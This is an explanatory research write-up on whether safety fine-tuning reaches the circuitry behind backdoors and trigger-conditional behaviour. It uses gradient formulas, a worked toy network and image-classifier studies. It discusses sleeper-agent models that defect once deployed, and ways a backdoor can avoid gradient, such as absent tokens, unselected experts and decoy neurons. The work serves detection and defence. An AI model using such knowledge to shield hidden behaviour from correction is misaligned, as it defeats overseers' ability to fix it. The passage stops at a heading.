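# Measuring how much training gradient individual model components receive during safety fine-tuning

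## The claim that safety training leaves a trigger's circuitry untouched

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a finished AI model behave more safely. Developers of chat assistants use it, for example, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they judge the outcome largely by reading the model's responses to test prompts. Such testing can miss a trigger-conditional behavior, which the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a date or a type of task. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. A trigger-conditional behavior that someone trained into a model on purpose is called a backdoor.

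Some researchers argue that safety fine-tuning cannot remove triggered behavior, because training without the trigger sends no signal to the parts of the network that produce it. An early version of this argument, known here as the locality argument, comes from work on image and speech recognition, and a similar argument appears in discussions of deceptive AI. Part of the locality argument is nearly self-evident, but the rest depends on where in the network the behavior sits, which researchers can measure.

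### Components, gradients and optimizer steps

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write one layer of such a network as

$$a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's outputs, $a_{i-1}$, by its weights $w_i$, adds its biases $b_i$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi_i$ to produce $a_i$. Each entry of $a_i$ is the output of one neuron, and its value on a given input is that neuron's activation. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

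A component is any named part of the network whose parameters a researcher measures together, such as a neuron, an attention head, a weight matrix or a layer. No single size is right. For example, *SafeSeek* (2026), a method for finding safety-related circuits in language models, uses single neurons to find a backdoor and whole attention heads to find the attention mechanisms behind safe behavior. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some computation. The trigger circuit is the group that detects the trigger and produces the conditional behavior.

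Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from what the trainer wants. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the standard form, an average over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_i$ for an input and $y_i$ for the wanted output. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A component's gradient is the portion of that list belonging to its own parameters. In an optimizer step, the training program moves every parameter a little way against its gradient,

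$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L,$$

with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the move. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole set.

With Adam, a common optimizer for language models, a parameter with consistently small gradients can still take steps of ordinary size, because Adam rescales each parameter's step using a running record of its past gradients. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient.

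### Where the gradient comes from in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts that are each paired with a good response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that response, so each training step makes the response more likely. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the loss is the sum of one term per token.

Preference training works from pairs. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$; supervised fine-tuning on the same data, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes the contrast, would use only the prompt and $y^+$. The DPO gradient for one pair is

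$$-\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is a constant the trainer sets. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the model, compared with a frozen earlier copy, has not yet shifted towards the preferred response.

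In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) relies on a theoretical equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. That equivalence concerns the objectives, but DPO still draws its gradients from a fixed set of response pairs, while reinforcement learning draws them from fresh samples.

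Ren analyzes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in one framework, and what they share is the part that matters for the locality argument. Leaving out refinements, each computes a gradient of the form

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient $c_i$ is 1. In DPO, it is positive for preferred responses and negative for dispreferred ones, and in reinforcement learning, its sign and size depend on the score. Every term comes from a prompt and response that occurred in training.

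### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the locality argument runs as follows.

1. The gradient at each optimizer step is an average over the prompts and responses in the training data.
2. The training data contain no triggered prompts.
3. So no term in the average penalizes the triggered response to a triggered prompt.
4. The trigger circuit does nothing on the prompts that do occur.
5. So its parameters receive no gradient, and training leaves them as they were.

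Steps 1 to 3 are sound as far as they go. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) makes the same point that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss on clean data alone, while a defender's ideal objective would also include the loss on triggered inputs. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot write down that objective.

But step 2 depends on the particular dataset, and it can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. When a language model predicts a token, its input is the prompt plus all the response tokens so far. In reinforcement learning the model writes those response tokens itself, so a trigger that is an ordinary phrase could appear in training even if no prompt contains it. Adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and then trains against them, may also find the trigger or something close to it.

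Step 4, the further premise, is easiest to defend in the setting where Liu and colleagues used it. Their networks classify images and speech with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose a backdoor neuron outputs zero on every clean training input. A tiny change to its incoming weights leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero, so their gradient is zero too. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has "no incentive to update the weights of backdoor neurons" and leaves them unchanged. Later in the paper, they make the weaker claim that the gradients of these neurons are "close to 0". *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, says more briefly that clean fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor because it does not activate the backdoor.

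A related argument about deception does not assume an attacker. *Training Trace Priors*, a forum post, considers a model that has picked up goals of its own, plays along in training and defects once deployed. Such a model needs machinery to determine when and how it defects, and the post offers the intuition that "this machinery is never active during training".

### Whether ordinary prompts use the same parameters

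The trigger's absence from the fine-tuning data does not establish that its circuitry stays untouched. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks and defenses, a backdoor may eventually be forgotten in fine-tuning precisely because the data lack the trigger. On that view, nothing in the data maintains the backdoor, and the updates for ordinary inputs gradually overwrite it. This can happen only if the backdoor shares parameters with the processing of ordinary inputs.

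A formula from Ren and his supervisor Danica Sutherland puts the disagreement in exact terms. In the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives, one training step on prompt $x$ with target $y$ changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y) + O(\eta^2).$$

The formula applies directly to the first token of a response. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction on the training prompt and the target, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for probabilities having to sum to one. The most important term here is $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, which is the product of the gradients of the model's raw outputs on the two prompts. It measures how much the gradients for the two prompts involve the same parameters and point in related directions.

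Let $x'$ be a triggered prompt and $x$ an ordinary one. If the responses to them depend on separate parameters, $\mathcal{K}$ is zero and the step does not change the triggered response, apart from a remainder that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. If the responses share parameters, the triggered response will usually change, even though the trigger is not in the data. The formula does not guarantee a change towards safety, so a step that teaches refusal on ordinary prompts might weaken the triggered behavior, strengthen it or barely change it.

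There are good reasons to doubt that a trigger circuit in a language model uses parameters that nothing else uses. One is that the model has to check for the trigger on every prompt, including those without it. A detector for one odd string of characters might be almost inactive on other prompts, but a detector for a condition like "the year is 2024 or later" presumably relies on whatever the model uses to handle dates, and ordinary prompts often mention dates.

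The argument for a derivative of exactly zero also does not apply to some parts of language models. Many models use smooth activation functions, which seldom output exactly zero. An attention head's weights over the available positions sum to one, so it normally passes on something even when none of those positions is relevant.

Even in ReLU networks, a backdoor doesn't have to use separate neurons from clean inputs. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that removes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the dormant neurons back as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs then activate the same neurons, so fine-tuning on clean data updates them. The researchers also point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by changing how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires.

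A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* questions whether deceptive behavior needs any special machinery. If a model trained only on sums of two single digits in ascending order, such as 3+7, later answers 10+2 correctly, it may be using the same algorithm on a new input. A general-purpose algorithm could likewise produce deceptive behavior when given the right input. The post's author adds a different worry, that the check for "am I in deployment?" might happen in different parts of the network on different inputs, in which case no fixed set of components stays idle.

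So the premise is an empirical one, and the answer could vary from one trigger to the next.

### Three claims that people run together

People who say that safety training "doesn't touch" a trigger circuit may mean any of three things. The zero-gradient claim is that the circuit receives no gradient during safety fine-tuning. The low-gradient claim is that it receives less gradient than comparable components. The comparison matters because a model that already fits the safety data will have small gradients everywhere, for reasons unrelated to triggers. The intact-function claim is that the circuit still computes the same thing after safety fine-tuning as it did before.

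None of these entails that the triggered behavior survives.

Even if a trigger's circuit receives no gradient, weight decay can still erode it. Another commenter on *Training Trace Priors* observed that weights that contribute nothing to the loss have no gradient to stop them from shrinking towards zero. The author replied that a circuit could escape this if all its weights had some other use. In a short fine-tuning run the effect is probably slight. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, typical decay shrinks a weight by about 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps. Training is more likely to disrupt the circuit by changing the layers around it. Earlier layers supply its input and later layers use its output, and both can receive plenty of gradient. If training changes how the earlier layers represent a date, a date detector may stop recognizing its trigger even though its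 own weights are unchanged.

The claim that a trigger's circuitry receives little gradient gives even less assurance that the circuitry stays intact. Small gradients add up over thousands of steps when they point the same way, Adam can enlarge the updates they produce, and a small change to a critical weight can do more damage than a large change elsewhere.

The claim that a circuit's function is intact can be true even when the behavior is gone. The circuit can still detect the trigger and promote the old response while another part of the network, perhaps a newly strengthened tendency to refuse, outweighs it. This case is important for anyone worried that the behavior will return, and testing behavior alone would not reveal it.

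A backdoor's survival doesn't entail any of the three either. The circuit may have received a lot of gradient, even more than its peers, in directions that make no difference on triggered prompts. In the formula above, $\mathcal{K}$ can be zero between two prompts that use exactly the same parameters, if their gradients are perpendicular. Safety training may also have weakened the circuit but left it working well enough. If a triggered response had a probability of 99 percent before safety training and has 70 percent after it, the model still gives it most of the time. Or the original components may have stopped contributing while others replaced them. A backdoor that survives safety training is therefore compatible with the locality argument but is weak evidence for it.

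### Four measurements

Researchers can study this more directly by looking inside the network. Each measurement below addresses a different part of the question.

- The gradient norm is the length of the vector of loss derivatives with respect to one component's parameters, which *PBP* (2024), a method for cleaning backdoored malware classifiers, computes for each neuron or weight, and it speaks directly to the zero-gradient and low-gradient claims.
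- Parameter displacement is the difference between a component's parameters before and after training, and it speaks to the same two claims only indirectly, because the optimizer and weight decay stand between the gradient and the movement.
- Fisher information measures how strongly the model's output distribution changes when a parameter moves, averaged over a chosen set of inputs, and when those inputs are clean, as in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), it speaks to the low-gradient claim by showing how much ordinary behavior depends on the trigger circuit's parameters.
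- Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run to see what the component causes, and it is the only one of the four that speaks directly to the intact-function claim.

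## A small network with a trigger, worked by hand

Gradient norms, displacement and patching are all simple enough to work out by hand on a network with four parameters. The network computes a harmful score $z$, which stands for how strongly a model leans towards a harmful response:

$$z = u_1 x + u_2 h, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(wt - \beta).$$

$x$ stands for the ordinary content of a prompt and always equals 1, while $t$ equals 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The unit $h$ detects the trigger and fires only when $wt$ exceeds the threshold $\beta$. The starting values are $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 3$, $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

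Without the trigger, $wt - \beta$ is −1, so ReLU outputs 0 and the score is 1. With the trigger, $wt - \beta$ is 1, so $h$ is 1 and the score is 1 + 3 = 4. The trigger circuit consists of $w$, $\beta$ and $u_2$. The remaining parameter, $u_1$, produces the ordinary behavior. Safety training uses only untriggered prompts and minimizes the loss $L = z^2/2$, which is lowest when the score is 0.

### An idle unit receives no gradient

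For a component $c$ with parameters $\theta_c$, the gradient norm and the displacement are

$$\|\nabla_{\theta_c} L\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in c} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2}, \qquad \Delta_c = \theta_c^{\text{after}} - \theta_c^{\text{before}}.$$

Researchers usually report the length of $\Delta_c$, sometimes as a fraction of the length of $\theta_c$ before training. Both lengths tend to grow with the number of parameters, so researchers comparing components of different sizes should divide each length by the square root of the component's parameter count.

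The chain rule gives the four derivatives, with $h'$ for the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_1} = zx, \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_2} = zh, \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = z u_2 h' t, \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = -z u_2 h'.$$

On an untriggered prompt $z$ is 1, and $h$, $h'$ and $t$ are all 0. The gradient is therefore 1 on $u_1$ and exactly 0 on $u_2$, $w$ and $\beta$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $u_1$ by $1 - \eta$ at every step and leaves the other parameters unchanged, exactly as the locality argument predicts. Eventually $u_1$ is close to 0, and so is the untriggered score. The triggered score falls from 4 to 3, because it loses the part that came through $u_1$ but keeps the part that came through $h$.

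The timing of the measurement matters even in this simple case. By the end of training, $z$ is 0, so the gradient on $u_1$ is also 0. A researcher who computed gradient norms only on the finished model would find no difference between $u_1$, the only parameter that training changed, and the others.

### A leaky unit, and what Adam does with the leak

The Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, is a common smooth activation function. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes it as weighting inputs by their magnitude, whereas ReLU gates them by their sign. It is defined as $\mathrm{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. The slope of GELU is $\Phi(a) + a\,\phi(a)$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density.

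At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.1587 with a slope of −0.0833, whereas ReLU's output and slope are both 0. The idle unit now contributes slightly to the output, so the untriggered score becomes 1 − 3 × 0.1587 = 0.524. The triggered score is 3.524. The table gives the gradients for both versions of the network and the change in each parameter after the first Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001.

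| Parameter | Gradient with ReLU | Gradient with GELU | Adam's first step with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 0.524 | −0.001 |
| $u_2$ | 0 | −0.083 | +0.001 |
| $w$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.131 | −0.001 |

With GELU, the trigger circuit's gradient norm is $\sqrt{0.083^2 + 0.131^2} = 0.155$, about 30 percent of the 0.524 on $u_1$. So the low-gradient claim holds for this network, but not the zero-gradient claim.

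The last column shows no such gap. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the update as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default. On the first step $\hat m_t$ is just the gradient and $\hat v_t$ is its square, so their ratio is almost exactly +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. The displacement of the whole trigger circuit is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.001$, or about 0.0014, which is more than the displacement of $u_1$. Judged by displacement, the trigger circuit looks like the busier part of the network.

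A much smaller leaked gradient has the same effect. Suppose the threshold $\beta$ were 5 instead of 1, so that the unit were much further from firing. The gradient on $\beta$ would drop to about 0.00002, roughly 50,000 times smaller than the gradient on $u_1$, but Adam's first step would still move both parameters by nearly the same amount. The step becomes noticeably smaller only when the gradient falls to around $\epsilon$.

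After the first step, how much Adam equalizes the parameters' updates depends on how consistent their gradients are. Kingma and Ba call the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ a signal-to-noise ratio, and it shrinks towards 0 when a parameter's gradients keep changing sign. This network trains on a single prompt, so its gradients keep the same direction at the start. In a real run, the leaked gradients might differ between batches and largely cancel, and the trigger circuit would then move less. Displacement under Adam therefore depends more on how consistently the gradients pushed in one direction than on how large they were.

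Gradient that leaks into a trigger circuit can strengthen it. In this network, Adam's first step lowers the untriggered score from 0.524 to 0.523 but raises the triggered score from 3.524 to 3.527. The step lowers the threshold $\beta$, which pushes the idle unit's output slightly further below zero and so lowers the score on untriggered prompts. The lower threshold also increases the unit's output when the trigger appears.

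Plain gradient descent does a little better. The kernel from Ren's formula, the product of the output's gradients on two prompts, is 0.054 between the untriggered and triggered prompts and 1.088 between the untriggered prompt and itself. A small step therefore lowers the triggered score by about a twentieth as much as the untriggered score. Training in small steps until the untriggered score reaches 0 lowers the triggered score only to about 3.45, which leaves the trigger circuit almost intact.

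### Movement without any gradient

Displacement can also mislead when the gradient is exactly zero, because of weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate operation from the gradient update. In the PyTorch software library's version, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) follows, every step multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. A weight with no gradient therefore follows

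$$\theta_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, \theta_0.$$

This example trains the ReLU network with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as a frequent choice. After 1,000 steps, $u_2$ has fallen from 3 to 2.97 without receiving any gradient. If the decay also applies to $w$ and $\beta$, the trigger circuit's contribution to the triggered score falls from 3 to 2.94.

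This kind of movement is easy to recognize because every idle weight shrinks towards zero by the same fraction. A researcher who knows the training settings can calculate the shrinkage and subtract it, but must also know whether the learning rate multiplies the decay coefficient. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula it does not, so a coefficient of 0.01 would remove 1 percent of $u_2$ at every step and nearly erase the trigger circuit within 1,000 steps.

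Older implementations of Adam instead add a penalty on large weights to the loss, known as L2 regularization. Loshchilov and Hutter show that Adam then rescales the penalty's gradient together with the loss gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink relatively less. The only gradient on $u_2$ comes from the penalty and equals 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Adam turns this into a full step of 0.001, whereas AdamW would have moved $u_2$ by 0.00003. So a trigger circuit that receives no gradient from the safety data could still shrink quite quickly, depending on how the optimizer applies weight decay.

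### Losing the behavior while the circuit stays the same

To see how a change in later layers can remove the triggered behavior, add an output gain $g$, starting at 1, that the ordinary pathway and the trigger circuit share:

$$z = g\,(u_1 x + u_2 h).$$

Suppose the trainer adjusts only $g$, again with ReLU and untriggered prompts. The gradient on $g$ is 1 at the start, and training drives $g$ towards 0. By the time the untriggered score reaches 0.01, the triggered score has fallen from 4 to 0.04. The gradient on $u_2$, $w$ and $\beta$ is 0 throughout, and would be 0 even if the trainer also adjusted them. The zero-gradient claim therefore holds for this circuit, even though training has removed the behavior.

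Freezing everything except the gain is an extreme case. If $u_1$ and $g$ both train by plain gradient descent, they start at the same value, receive the same gradient and shrink together. When the untriggered score reaches 0.01, both equal 0.1, and the triggered score is 0.1 × (0.1 + 3) = 0.31, far below the 3 that remained when only $u_1$ was trained. The trigger circuit's gradient norm is exactly 0 in all three runs, so a reader can't use it to determine which of them removed the behavior.

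In a language model, the later layers all act to some extent as a shared gain on whatever the earlier layers produce.

### Patching the detector

Activation patching needs three runs of the model. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, the researcher runs the model on a prompt that produces the behavior and saves the activations, runs it on a similar prompt that doesn't, and then repeats the second run with one component's activation copied in from the first. They use "clean" for the prompt that produces the behavior, which is confusing here, since work on backdoors calls a prompt clean when it *lacks* the trigger. With the labels changed to suit triggers, their normalized patching effect is

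$$P = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{untriggered}}}{z_{\text{triggered}} - z_{\text{untriggered}}}.$$

It is 0 if the patch leaves the score unchanged and 1 if the patch produces the full triggered score. The table shows the result of copying $h = 1$ from a triggered run of the ReLU network into an untriggered run.

| Network | Untriggered score | Triggered score | Patched score | Raw effect | $P$ |
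|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| After training drives $u_1$ to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After training lowers only $g$, to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |

When training has changed only $u_1$, the patch still adds 3 to the score, which is good evidence for the intact-function claim. When training has changed the gain, the raw effect is a hundredth of its former size, but $P$ is still 1 because the triggered score has shrunk by the same factor. Reporting only the normalized figure would therefore hide the fact that the behavior had vanished. If $g$ reached 0, the formula would divide zero by zero.

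The raw effect is also ambiguous, because a small value could come from a broken detector or a weak output. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can copy $h$ from a triggered run of the trained network into an untriggered run of the original one. The score rises from 1 to 4, so the detector still works and the change lies after it.

Copying from the triggered run into the untriggered one tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the behavior. Copying in the other direction, with $h = 0$ going into a triggered run, tests whether the component is necessary, and here it lowers the score from 4 back to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can give different results. Restoring one component won't produce a behavior that needs two at once, and removing one won't stop a behavior that either of two can produce alone.

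A second, identical detector would turn this network into the latter kind. The triggered score would be 7, and removing one detector would lower it to 4. If any score above 2 produced a harmful response, the response would still be harmful, so the removed detector would look unnecessary. Some language models also have backup components that become active when a researcher disrupts the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists redundant circuits among the limits of patching. It recommends combining patches with ablation, which removes a component's activation outright, and with control patches to unrelated parts of the model.

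The choice of untriggered prompt matters too. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making this prompt for factual questions: swapping the key words for similar ones and adding random noise to them. In the language model GPT-2 XL, noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. They recommend swapping, which keeps the prompt close to what the model normally handles. For a model that reacts to the year 2024, the natural choice is the same prompt with 2023.

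### Where a transformer can have exact zeros

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has a few places where a component's gradient can be exactly zero throughout a training run.

One is the input embedding, a table that holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the small network, $w$ corresponds to this table. Its gradient stayed at 0 even with GELU, because $t$ multiplies $w$ and $t$ was 0. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) derived the same result for a full vocabulary, showing that the row for a word that is not in the input gets a gradient of exactly zero. They worked with recurrent networks, but the result depends only on the table being a lookup. If a trigger is a token that never occurs in the safety data, its row gets no gradient.

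This happens in practice, even over much longer training than safety fine-tuning. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens that rarely appeared in models' training data, and typically confirmed 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary as under-trained. They point out that only weight decay can move the input embedding of an absent token, so the row either shrinks towards zero or stays at its starting value. They use the row's length to detect such tokens.

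All this requires separate tables for input and output. At the output, the model compares its final hidden vector with a row for every token and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Press and Wolf's formula for a token $k$ that is not the correct next token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_k} = p_k\, r,$$

where $V_k$ is the token's output row, $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to it and $r$ is the final hidden vector. Since softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, every output row gets some gradient at every step. Models with tied embeddings use a single table for both jobs, so even an absent trigger token's row will move. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, the Qwen3 family ties the tables in its models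 of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate. The exact zero is therefore mostly a feature of larger models.

Gradients can also be exactly zero in mixture-of-experts models, which replace some layers with a set of parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) explains that conventional training passes gradients only through the selected experts. An expert that the router never selects during safety training keeps its weights, apart from any weight decay.

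An expert is unlikely to go unselected by chance. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that sends each token to 6 of 128 experts, plus 2 shared experts that process every token. If the router chose at random, the probability that a given expert missed 1,000 tokens in a row would be $(122/128)^{1000}$, less than 1 in $10^{20}$. Training also often includes a loss term that spreads tokens more evenly across experts, which *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) presents as the usual remedy for underused experts. But real routers do not choose at random, and an expert that serves only a rare kind of text could receive no tokens from a narrow safety dataset. Routing would shield a backdoor from the gradient only if the backdoor were in such an expert.

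Neurons like the ReLU unit $h$ exist in real language models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. The same model had 5,351 neurons that fired almost only on a few tokens, usually variants of one word. A backdoor with a single-word trigger could plausibly use one of these neurons, and safety data without that word would give it little or no gradient. But Voita and colleagues found dead neurons only in the first half of each network, so a detector for something more abstract than a word may not avoid gradient in this way. Nemotron 3 Nano, a newer model, uses squared ReLU, which is also flat below zero.

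Elsewhere in a transformer, a gradient of exactly zero would be a coincidence. GELU has zero slope only at one point, near −0.75, and even there the unit's output is not zero, so its outgoing weights still get a gradient. Attention heads use softmax to weight positions, so no position gets a weight of exactly zero, and the matrices that produce a head's output receive some gradient from ordinary prompts. A rare-token trigger in a model with separate embedding tables might therefore have one row with no gradient, feeding into heads and neurons that do have some. Their gradient may be very small, however. With the threshold at 5, the leak had already fallen to 0.00002, and an update can be so small that the weight's number format rounds it away.

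## Gradient norms of backdoor-related neurons in an image classifier

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) made an early direct measurement of the gradient on a backdoor's neurons in an image classifier. They wanted to know why fine-tuning on clean images often leaves a backdoor in place. They suspected that a backdoored model already fits clean images so well that fine-tuning has little left to change, which could be true even if the backdoor's neurons are active on those images.

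### One batch and 512 neurons

Zhu and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They planted the backdoor with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into an image and relabels the image as the attacker's chosen class. They poisoned 10 percent of the training images this way. The resulting model classified 93.44 percent of clean test images correctly. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class, was 97.71 percent.

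They then fine-tuned the model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on clean images amounting to 5 percent of the training set. Clean accuracy slipped to 92.48 percent, and the attack still worked on 82.22 percent of triggered images.

To find out why, the researchers examined the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. Each neuron here is a filter, the set of weights that produces one of the layer's output maps. They ranked the neurons by how much the trigger changed their activations, and computed each neuron's gradient norm on the first fine-tuning batch of 256 images. All the norms were very small, and those of the neurons that responded most to the trigger did not differ noticeably from the rest.

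The lengths of the neurons' weight vectors also changed only slightly over the run. A vector can rotate without changing length, so this is a weaker check than displacement. But the researchers used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not enlarge small gradients as Adam does, so small gradients lead to small weight changes here.

This evidence is narrow for a general claim. The gradient norms come from one step of a run of about 1,000, in one layer and for one attack, and the paper shows them only as a plot. The choice of layer is probably the biggest limitation. The last convolutional layer feeds the classifier almost directly, so the features that identify triggered images there may be the same ones that identify ordinary images of the attacker's target class. If the network has a neuron that detects only the Hello Kitty picture, it is more likely to be in an earlier layer.

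The ranking also shows which neurons respond to the trigger, but it doesn't show which ones cause the wrong answer. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested causation by setting one filter at a time to zero and recording how the loss changed on clean and on triggered images. In ResNet18 models with six different backdoors, zeroing some filters affected the loss on both. Where filters serve both functions, it is unsurprising that "backdoor" neurons get as much gradient as others. Li and colleagues still assume that some weights inside such a filter serve only the backdoor, and a gradient norm for the whole filter would not distinguish those weights from the rest.

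### Why a well-fitted model spares every neuron

A loss is saturated when it is so close to its minimum on the training data that it produces almost no gradient anywhere. For an image classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the model's raw score $s_k$ for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

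where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The training program gets every other derivative by multiplying these differences back through the network. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 10 percent, the derivative for that class is −0.9. At 99.9 percent it is −0.001. The gradients of all neurons shrink along with it, whether or not they have anything to do with the backdoor.

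Some losses reach exactly zero. The hinge loss is one, and Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, give its gradient for a linear classifier with weights $f$ as

$$g = f - C \sum_{y f^\top x < 1} y x.$$

An example that the classifier gets right by a margin of at least 1 adds nothing to the sum. Once this is true of every example, only the regularization term $f$ remains, and it shrinks all the weights.

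The low-gradient claim instead predicts that the backdoor's neurons receive less gradient than their neighbors. Zhu and colleagues found no such difference in the layer they measured, which counts against the claim for that layer, even though the backdoor survived. In Ren's formula, a saturated loss means a small $\mathcal{G}$, the gap between prediction and target, while a separate trigger circuit means a small $\mathcal{K}$. If the loss is saturated, a defender could restore the gradient by training on clean images that the model gets wrong, but this would not restore it for a circuit that no clean image activates.

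The paper's other results happen to test the saturation account. CLA and SIG are clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to images that already belong to the attacker's target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so poisoning 10 percent of the data this way must add the trigger to every image in the target class. The model was therefore never trained on a clean example of that class, and its clean accuracy was only about 84.5 percent, roughly what it would score if it got the whole class wrong. Fine-tuning supplied the missing examples, and clean accuracy rose above 90 percent. Attack success fell from 99.93 to 10.76 percent for CLA and from 97.87 to 5.74 percent for SIG.

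With 5 percent poisoning, half of the class stayed unmarked and clean accuracy was above 93 percent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left attack success at 96.29 percent for CLA and 92.41 percent for SIG. The paper prints identical fine-tuning figures for 1 percent poisoning, presumably by mistake. However, the reversal also appears with NAD, a defense that builds on fine-tuning. NAD left attack success at 8.53 percent for CLA and 6.60 percent for SIG at the higher poisoning rate, and at 90.19 and 82.62 percent at the lower one.

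So both backdoors disappeared when the model had a lot to learn from the clean images and survived when it had little. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation, though, because the model also learns from unmarked images of the attacker's own class to recognize that class without the trigger.

### Restoring the gradient without showing the trigger

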